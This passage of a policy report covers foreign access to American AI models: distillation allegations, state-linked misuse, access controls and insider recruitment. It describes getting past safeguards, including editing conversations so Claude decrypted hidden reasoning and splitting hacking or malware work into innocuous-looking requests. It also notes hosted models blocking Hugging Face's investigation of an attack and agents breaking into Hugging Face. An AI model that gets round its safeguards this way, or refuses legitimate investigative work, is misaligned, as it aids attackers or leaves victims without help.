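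The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data. An outsider would have to get them past the developer's filters and might never find out whether he had succeeded. The hidden behaviour would then have to survive the developer's tests and the further training that turns a raw model into a product. Finally, the phrase would have to appear in a prompt at the right moment, which is hard to arrange when the target is someone else's computer system.

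An employee who could edit the training data would bypass the filters, though he would still have to get past the later training and the tests. The developer could make this harder by recording every change to the data and requiring a second person to approve it. That would inconvenience the staff who prepare the data, but it would interfere with research much less than isolating the weights would.

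## Copying a model by training on its answers

A developer that keeps its weights secure can still lose part of their value, because its customers can train another model on the answers they receive, a practice called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese competitors of doing this on a huge scale. Chinese officials call the accusations groundless but defend distillation as normal practice, so much of the dispute is about how the Chinese companies got the answers and how much they gained from them.

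### How one model learns from another

Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to get better at repairing faulty programs. The developer sends 50,000 programming problems to a stronger model, the teacher. It collects the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning when available, and throws out any repair that fails a test. Then it trains the student on the rest.

During training, the student predicts each word of the teacher's answer from the words before it. If it gave the teacher's word a probability of only 5 per cent, the training software adjusts the student's weights to make that probability a little higher next time. This reduces the sum of −log *p* over the whole answer, where *p* is the probability the student gave each word. A word at 5 per cent adds about 3.0 to that sum, and a word at 50 per cent adds about 0.7. After enough examples, the student also gives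 better answers to problems it has not seen.

The number of examples can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

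The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. CNAS says a teacher can also remove errors from training data and grade the student's own attempts. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether the student has correctly converted a large piece of software to another programming language. Because grading lets the student learn from its own best attempts instead of imitating the teacher, the student could in principle find a solution that the teacher would not have written.

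### Authorised and unauthorised copying

Developers distil models with permission all the time. They make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers do the same with its models. What CNAS calls "adversarial distillation" uses the same technique, but the definition in its June 2026 report adds several conditions:

- The developer extracts a model's abilities at scale.
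- It gets access without authorisation, for example with false credentials or by evading a contractual, identity or geographic restriction.
- It uses what it extracts to develop AI models.
- It does this for a foreign adversary, or for an organisation under an adversary's jurisdiction or direction.

Under this definition, a private Chinese company that opened thousands of fake accounts would be carrying out adversarial distillation even if its government knew nothing about it, but an American start-up that did the same would not. The Shanghai experiment was probably too small to count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a broader definition that doesn't depend on the copier's nationality. It stresses that the student model gains the teacher's abilities without its safety measures.

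Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using answers to train competing models, but violating those terms is normally just a breach of contract. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may also be wire fraud or unauthorised computer access, which are crimes. The legal case against how the accused companies allegedly gained access is therefore much stronger than the case against their alleged training on the answers.

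### The allegations

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and collect answers systematically. Google reported the same month that someone had sent its models more than 100,000 prompts to extract their reasoning, but did not name a company.

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A second report in September accused seven. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives most of the later figures in this table.

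| Company | February 2026 allegation | September 2026 allegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 exchanges, for reasoning, grading and replies on censored topics | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million, for coding, data analysis and use of software tools | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million, for coding and use of software tools | Named |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million from May to July, for reasoning |
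| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in June and July, for reasoning |
| Xiaomi, SenseTime | Not named | Named |

Between the two reports, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. According to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, Anthropic's letter described 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June. The September count covers some of the same weeks, so adding the two counts would include some exchanges twice. If both describe the same activity, either more than 120 million exchanges came after 5 June or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

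Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence by comparing internet addresses and the technical details attached to each request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. The details of DeepSeek's requests led to particular researchers, and the details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

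This evidence is fairly specific about who sent the requests, although Anthropic holds it and outsiders cannot check it. It is weaker on what the companies did with the answers. Not every exchange was necessarily used as a training example, since an engineer at an AI company might use Claude to write ordinary code, and Anthropic says that Alibaba also used it to build internal training software. Anthropic has better evidence that Alibaba's main campaign was meant to collect training data, because a fixed instruction in every request made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and few ordinary customers would need that millions of times.

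Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used another method too. According to Infobae, Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model. This could have satisfied those customers while giving Moonshot realistic training problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that one forwarded query contained live credentials tied to a Russian defence agency.

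On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

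Saying that Beijing knows Chinese companies distil American models is a much weaker charge than saying it directs them to. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but doesn't instruct companies to distil American models.

### The replies

Most of the accused companies have said little. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory. Moonshot declined to comment to another news agency.

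China's commerce ministry responded on behalf of those accused. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as arguing that distillation is a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. This is a fair reply to objections to distillation itself, but it doesn't address the allegation about fake accounts.

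In an interview for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also named SenseTime less than three months later.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers.

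### What a campaign might cost

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, roughly estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. That is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

Assume 10,000 tokens per exchange and a price of $50 per million tokens, which Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives for answers from Fable. The cost is then:

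16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

160,000 million-token units × $50 = $8 million

At 25,000 tokens per exchange, the answers would cost $20 million. A large training run might cost $300 million, and the answers would cost 3 to 7 per cent of that.

The actual cost was probably lower. Fable was Anthropic's most advanced model, and the price applies only to tokens the model generates, whereas some of the tokens counted were in prompts. The American agencies also say Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. But on the same assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $75 million, a serious expense even for a large company.

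The comparison also exaggerates the saving, because a company that distills a model still has to train the student. Distillation mainly saves the work of writing and checking good examples, and some failed experiments. It also saves some computing power, because the teacher runs on American chips, which leaves the company's own chips free for other work.

### How much the student gains

American and Chinese accounts differ most on how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. According to Caixin Global (2026), the joint advisory calls it "the core — not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms,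 data and model design.

CNAS bases part of its argument on the number of tokens taken from Claude. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of training that taught its R1 model to imitate good answers. CNAS says the tokens taken from Claude would exceed this by orders of magnitude, even divided among the three companies accused in February. Lambert's estimate implies that a one-third share would be 8 to 21 times as large, which is closer to one order of magnitude.

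The exchanges were also split very unevenly, with DeepSeek accounting for less than 1 per cent of them. At the same rate, that is between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's own set. The February figures therefore suggest that MiniMax could have gained a great deal, but they can't explain much of DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek's alleged 12.1 million exchanges in July could have supplied far more, if it used them for training.

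Controlled tests have been small. Epoch AI measured some publicly available distilled models and found that distillation meaningfully improved their scores on particular tests. Chinese models also come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Copying the skills that are easiest to extract from answers would produce this pattern, but CNAS accepts that it would also appear if Chinese developers had focused on the skills that customers pay for.

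Wang Xiang of Fudan University wrote that China's AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthrough.

The newest evidence is a delay at Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One anonymous person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the claim. If this single source is right, answers from American models mattered to Z.ai's schedule.

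Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, the same week. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, it would support the Chinese developers' claim that their own engineering matters too.

On this evidence, distillation probably speeds up companies that are already good at training models, especially in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and write code. It seems much less likely to explain how they built a strong model in the first place. The White House acknowledged in an April memorandum that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said that Chinese companies distil American models and so "can never get ahead of us". That may be true of a company that only imitates American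 models, but less so of one that uses them to grade its own models' solutions.

A student may also lack its teacher's safeguards. A distiller that wants coding skill collects successful programs and has little reason to collect refusals to help with a cyberattack. Anthropic considers the safeguards unlikely to survive. The distiller could add safeguards of its own, so the danger depends partly on whether it wants to.

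### Buying training data instead

A Chinese laboratory can also openly buy training data from American companies. Firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor build specialised training data with AI developers, because text collected from the internet is no longer enough. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms are selling such data to Chinese laboratories, and that Washington has concentrated on chips and ignored the sellers. He thinks the government could stop the sales under existing law.

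The laboratory can also buy data that serves much the same purpose as distilled answers. If a programming problem comes with a reliable test, the student model can practise on it and learn from its successes without consulting an American model. Defences against distillation would not stop the sale, because the seller knows who its customer is and the laboratory doesn't need to deceive it.

The trade also weakens one argument that Chinese companies depend on distillation. CNAS points out that China's industry for expert-written data is relatively undeveloped, and suggests that Chinese developers may be getting this material from American models instead. If they can buy it from American firms, the small size of the domestic industry is weaker evidence of distillation.

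Controlling the sales would be easier than catching fake accounts, because the sellers are known and have contracts. BIS would still have to define which data the controls covered, since products as different as a set of medical exam questions and a simulated office for training an AI agent could both improve a model. Chinese companies could also hire their own programmers and scientists to write replacements, so a ban might raise their costs more than it limited their models.

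### Defences at the developers

American developers look for unusual patterns across accounts. A single request to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. It can then ban the accounts, but one reseller network ran more than 20,000 at once and replaced those it lost. CloseAI, a Chinese reseller, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, according to CNAS.

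Developers also hide the model's reasoning. Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that the model can continue where it left off. Distillers found they could make Claude decrypt a block and print it by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that now rejects a block if anyone has changed the conversation that produced it.

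The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several other models, including Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, so a distiller with an older account could still try the trick there. The check inconveniences honest developers whose software shortens long conversations to save money. It protects only the reasoning, so a customer still receives the final answer and can ask Claude to grade another model's work.

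Distillers can switch to another model when one is better protected. Zhipu allegedly tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable, found its defences too hard to get past and switched to the older Opus 4.6. That is a partial success for Anthropic, since the copy is then trained on a weaker model's answers.

No single company sees a whole campaign if the distiller spreads its requests across several services. Amazon, for example, promises customers who use Claude through its cloud that it won't share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer. CNAS therefore proposes a shared database of coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, similar to the one that internet companies use to remove terrorist material. Two companies with matching fingerprints would know they were probably facing the same campaign, without revealing what their customers wrote.

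Anthropic says it shares technical warning signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and the Frontier Model Forum has started to help its members do the same. Elon Musk's xAI, which develops Grok, one of the models named in the September advisory, was not a member in June 2026. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can defeat the resellers and their customers. Z.ai's reported delay suggests that companies can at least slow them down.

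### Washington's response

On 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. The accusation appeared in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Defense One (2026) notes that the memorandum did not name any of the groups. According to The Next Web, the administration promised to share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The September advisory partly kept the first promise by naming companies and describing their methods.

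The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April, a week after its introduction. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require regular assessments of distillation campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. It would also require the agencies that control the Entity List to decide formally whether to add each company identified. The bill would still need to pass both chambers to become law.

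The administration could add companies to the Entity List without the bill. Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and listings "will be on the table" where distillation crossed into theft. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that Washington had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October. When Reuters asked about this on 17 November, the Commerce Department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's. Beijing has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against its companies on these grounds.

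BIS also does not currently treat a model's answers over an API as a controlled item, so CNAS concludes that American providers might still be able to serve a listed company lawfully. CNAS's proposed ban on supplying AI services would instead rely on the president's emergency powers, with the Remote Access Security Act to back it up.

Such a ban would change little at Anthropic, which already refuses to sell Claude to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad. It would matter more for providers with looser rules. The accused companies allegedly got access under false names, so a provider would still have to identify them before it could obey the ban.

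## Foreign state use of American models through accounts and open weights

Copying a model takes a huge number of its answers, but a police officer or an intelligence analyst may need only a few hundred. State-linked users have opened accounts with American developers to break into networks, watch dissidents, write propaganda and design weapons software. Others have downloaded open-weight models, which require no account. Most of what is known about the account holders comes from the developers, who find them, ban them and decide what to publish.

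### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's label for people it has caught abusing AI. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the group in mid-September and spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts. The attackers posed as security testers and targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

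The group built software that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked like ordinary security work, which made the group's claim to be running authorised tests easier to believe. People chose the targets, approved the break-ins and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

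Anthropic estimates, from the speed and volume of requests, that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This figure measures labour, and an ordinary scanning program that probes thousands of machines also does most of the labour in an attack. People still made the most important decisions and had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

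Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers questioned the claim of autonomy. Some had found that AI agents still needed human help with multi-step tasks and were not much better than older hacking tools at automating attacks. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. He expected existing defences to catch the group's mostly open-source tools, according to Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*.

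The attribution to China is also hard to check, because Anthropic did not publish the evidence that pointed to China in particular. The company describes a well-resourced, professional operation that chose targets of intelligence value and apparently handed its access to other teams, which is consistent with a state operation. China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking.

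### Faster work and new abilities

Anthropic gave more evidence the following year, including indicators of compromise for several hacking groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts that the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. These are some of the cases with a known or possible link to a state:

| User | Use of Claude | Anthropic's view of the state link |
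|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking hackers | Phishing, stealing mailboxes and drone software, rebuilding malware | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group |
| Chinese-speaking hackers in Changsha | Looking for unknown flaws in security products; attacks on about 50 organisations | No sponsor named; two were undergraduates |
| A Chinese operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria | Profiling people and trying to recruit informants | Probably a contractor for state security, with low confidence |
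| Chinese police and security offices | Daily reports on dissidents; a list of ten citizens to "control" | Linked to municipal security bodies |
| Two Iranian units | Surveillance software, including a malicious browser extension | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies, with high confidence |
| A Chinese defence researcher | Software for choosing which radars and air defences to jam | Linked to institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences |
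| An operator working for the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written UN testimony | Government officials, with high confidence |

The Emirates are not an American adversary, and American companies sell AI there. A block on hostile countries would not have stopped that operation.

Most of these users did familiar work faster or with fewer people. Anthropic says none of the hacking operations depended on a technique new to defenders. A Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious groups used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once required many teams of analysts. The defence researcher already knew how to design jamming software, and used Claude to take it through 12 versions. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and several air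 bases.

The Syrian operation comes closer to showing a new ability. Its operator knew no Arabic but kept up a recruitment effort for several days, while Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. China's security services can presumably hire Arabic speakers, so the ability was newer to the contractor than to the state. The same may be true of a North Korean employment scheme that Anthropic described in August 2025, in which workers with weak English and little programming skill used Claude to get and keep remote technical jobs.

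Speed alone could sometimes change the outcome. When security products began to detect the Russian group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote and tested it until the products missed it again. Malware writers have always done this, but defenders used to gain some time from each detection. The Changsha group had agents search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month that were previously unknown. The group did its hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which makes it harder to say whom it was working for.

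By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks in under two years, and most of them were adding AI to old methods, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. IT Brew (2025) reports that people linked to Chinese government entities had asked ChatGPT for help monitoring social media on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement had planned influence campaigns as part of "cyber special operations", according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

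Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from Iran, China, North Korea and Russia were using its Gemini models for research, translation and coding. It saw the hackers become more productive but not gain new abilities. In July 2025, Microsoft counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

Most of the material in the influence operations that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response, so more content does not necessarily mean more influence. The exceptions had state media behind them. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator used Claude to prepare items for a radio station that the mercenary Wagner Group had founded. The operator already had an audience through the station, which broadcast the items every day.

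### What the companies can see

Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. It separately reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone who read only the case studies would think such use was much more harmful than this review suggests, though the review would have missed users who hid their ties to those institutions well.

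A company can usually see what a user asked for but not what happened next. Anthropic saw a cell in northern Yemen use Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The cell came back within hours to ask what had gone wrong, and Anthropic inferred that a test had failed. Few users provide such evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that a user may turn to different models at different stages of an operation, so each developer sees only part of it.

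Attribution is uncertain even when accounts look alike. After two apparently Chinese influence operations posted some of the same images, OpenAI judged the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". Developers also have an interest in appearing vigilant, and Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on China, but outsiders have corroborated some of their cases. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described the technique that the Russian group used to send malware to guests through hotel Wi-Fi.

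The most important question for policy is how much worse the same group would have done without an American model, and the reports are weakest on it. Anthropic estimates how much AI changed a group's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group. A useful test would give similar teams the same harmless hacking exercise, some with Claude and others with the best open-weight model. If both sets of teams did equally well, banning the accounts would deny a state very little.

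### Models anyone can download

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They started from a version with 13 billion weights and trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not switch off a model that the researchers had already downloaded.

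ChatBIT showed that the Chinese military could obtain and adapt an American open-weight model, but not that China gained much from it. The researchers had described a prototype, and the version of Llama they used was already old. Meta called the use of one outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was spending on its own AI.

The Chinese army's documented work with downloadable models now mostly involves DeepSeek, and Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models. American government evaluators called Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Other states use Chinese models too. Google reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers had deployed malware in Ukraine that queried Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model for commands to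 run.

Some users combine the two kinds of access. The Chinese researcher who built the jamming software used Claude to write the code and connected the software to a model on his institution's internal network. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The platform uses a model running on local machines to write reports on people. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the platform kept working. Anthropic did not name the local model, so it may not be American.

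### What export controls can still reach

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The weights themselves are a poor chokepoint because the EAR generally do not cover freely available software, and even the Diffusion Rule controlled only the weights of closed models. Just Security expects any attempt to control open models to be porous, and proposes that officials judge each model's risks and choose a suitable form of release.

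That would move the decision to before publication, when the developer still has the only copy and a mistake can still be prevented. But Washington could apply such a rule only to American developers, so a state denied the next Llama model could download a Chinese one instead, such as the next version of Alibaba's Qwen.

Chips are another possible chokepoint, but their effectiveness depends on the size of the model and the number of users. At two bytes per weight, the 13-billion-weight Llama takes up about 26 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre chip. A model with two trillion weights takes up about 4,000 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding that model would take 29 of them, a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands that Washington has licensed for individual Chinese companies. Chip controls could therefore make it expensive to offer a large open model to millions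 of people, but would be unlikely to prevent a single military laboratory from using one.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also restrict what Americans may do to support military intelligence in China and several other countries, even when the item involved is not controlled. An American engineer who helped a Chinese military intelligence unit adapt Llama could break the law even though the weights are free to download, but the restriction would not affect a Chinese engineer working alone in Beijing.

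China may itself restrict some of the supply of its open-weight models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, an article by Shivam in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, describes draft Chinese rules that cover 23 AI-related technologies. The thresholds for models include two trillion weights, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, and a place in the world's top ten. The rules would not restrict access through an API. If Beijing adopted them and refused licences for open publication, Russia or Iran might find the strongest Chinese models harder to download, but the Chinese military would keep its access.

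### Who may open an account

Developers' own rules restrict access to hosted models much as export controls restrict access to chips. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia or Iran. A block by country is easy to apply to someone who connects from Beijing with a Chinese payment card, but it does not cover a Chinese company's office in Singapore.

Anthropic closed that gap on paper in September 2025 by barring any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries it does not serve, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law could compel such a subsidiary to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. The rule resembles the BIS restriction on subsidiaries that the US government suspended soon afterwards, but it depends on where the owner is based, not on whether the owner is on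 a government list.

An ownership threshold of 50 per cent is clear, but that also lets companies see how to stay below it. A Chinese parent might control a company with only 45 per cent of the shares if it also had the right to appoint the chief executive. Hidden ownership is a bigger problem. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a shell company that had no visible connection to MiniMax and resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

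Identity checks are meant to catch some of this. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or use from a blocked country, the company can require the user to prove his identity, and it bans accounts that fail. This is much less intrusive than checking everyone, but it works only after an account has looked suspicious.

The developers also filter requests. When an Iranian user building surveillance malware made ten openly malicious requests, Claude refused nine. It refused less consistently when he broke the work into small pieces that resembled ordinary web development. A Russian procurement manager who wanted to evade European trade controls was even harder to detect, because he mostly asked for supplier lists, price quotes and tender documents, which thousands of honest businesses also need.

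In a trusted-access programme, a developer withholds a dangerous ability from the public version of a model and gives it to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's Project Glasswing does this for defenders who use Mythos to find software flaws, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved users looser cyber safeguards. Such a programme would have required GTG-1002 to prove its claim that it was a security company.

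Anthropic now thinks advanced biology needs the same treatment. It found two researchers in state-supported programmes using Claude to study toxins and venoms, and its filters had let most of the work through. The same research could lead to painkillers or weapons, and a filter can't tell from the requests which is intended. Knowing the laboratory and its funders might help.

### Getting around the rules

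In the simplest form of evasion, users in Russia and China rented American servers or used virtual private networks so that their requests seemed to come from a permitted country. Others bought access from resellers or used access keys stolen from legitimate customers. A stolen key is especially useful because the customer pays the bill and the activity appears under the customer's name.

Banning accounts may achieve little, as the case of one reseller shows. Its platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists and some with military connections, in countries where Anthropic does not sell. It sent requests through American infrastructure and a service that kept no record of their content, and it used a competitor's model for sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and then routed biology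 questions to several models that were more permissive.

Anthropic's safeguards did limit another researcher in a blocked country, who wanted help with work on dangerous bird flu viruses. Its filters confined him to its weakest models, which gave him mostly clerical help. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models by anyone in the report. Stronger safeguards and restricted access may explain this, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

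Identity checks can be evaded. A Russian-speaking criminal group tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other online services, then took over the verified sessions. The group later attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to access an unreleased Claude model. It failed, and Anthropic says the group never breached the company's own systems. A state could use the same methods with more patience, or recruit someone who already had approved access. The hobbyists who reached Mythos through a contractor did so without a state's resources.

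### The cost to legitimate users

Each of these rules also affects people who pose no threat. A block on Iran keeps out Iranian dissidents as well as the state units that monitor them. An ownership rule treats a European carmaker with a Chinese majority shareholder like a company in Beijing. Hospitals and law firms may want a provider to keep no record of their requests, but Anthropic says it needs to retain some data to identify misuse of its models' most sensitive biological capabilities.

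Trusted access requires the people who most need the restricted abilities to apply, wait and show that they qualify. This is easier for a large American bank than for a small foreign laboratory. In July 2026 Anthropic still limited Mythos to approved American institutions, so a well-qualified defender in Japan or India could be denied access for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use hosted models to investigate the attack. The models blocked the work, and Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. The records of a real attack look much like the preparations for one, so a filter strict enough to stop an attacker may also stop the victim from investigating. A trusted-access programme could have made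 an exception for Hugging Face if someone had approved the company before the attack.

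## Pressure through employees, executives, investors and host governments

A state whose agents can't get past a developer's identity checks might turn to someone who already has access. It could order one of its citizens to help, threaten his family or pay him. It could also buy a share in his employer, or use its power over land and electricity that the employer needs. These methods don't require a false account and may leave little for a security team to find.

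A foreign government has an opportunity to apply pressure whenever an engineer has close relatives in its country or whenever it owns shares in a company. Evidence that governments have used such opportunities is much rarer, and most of it comes from outside AI.

### What Chinese law requires

American officials who worry about compelled cooperation usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. In English translation, Article 7 says that all organisations and citizens shall "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation".

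On the broad reading, these articles allow Beijing to compel any Chinese citizen or company to help, wherever they are. The law also lets the agencies work abroad. A person who wanted to refuse could not count on an independent court to protect him.

Some scholars think the duty is narrower. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, points out that commentators often quote Article 7 without its qualifications. The help has to be lawful, another article requires the agencies to respect individual rights, and the penalties apply to obstructing intelligence work. A citizen who declined to volunteer information would not obviously be obstructing that work. But Daum thinks the exact wording matters less than people suppose, because Chinese authorities can pressure people without relying on the law.

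The difference between the two readings matters most to a company in China deciding whether it can refuse a request. It matters less to an engineer in San Francisco, whom a Chinese court would struggle to punish. An official could still threaten his parents' jobs, and would not need Article 7 to do it. His exposure therefore depends more on whether he has relatives or property within Beijing's reach than on his nationality. The law is a much stronger reason for concern about Chinese carriers and subsidiaries than for suspicion of every Chinese employee abroad.

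### Recruitment that courts have examined

American criminal cases show how states have recruited insiders. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese state security officer, sought out engineers at Western aviation companies. In 2017 his associates invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in Nanjing and paid his expenses. By the time Xu asked the engineer for technical information, the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. A jury convicted Xu in 2021 of conspiring to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years.

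Saudi Arabia recruited an employee of an American technology company. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships at Twitter, received at least $300,000 and a luxury watch from a Saudi official's circle and looked up information about the kingdom's critics. A San Francisco jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of searching thousands of accounts for the same official, but he left for Saudi Arabia before they could arrest him.

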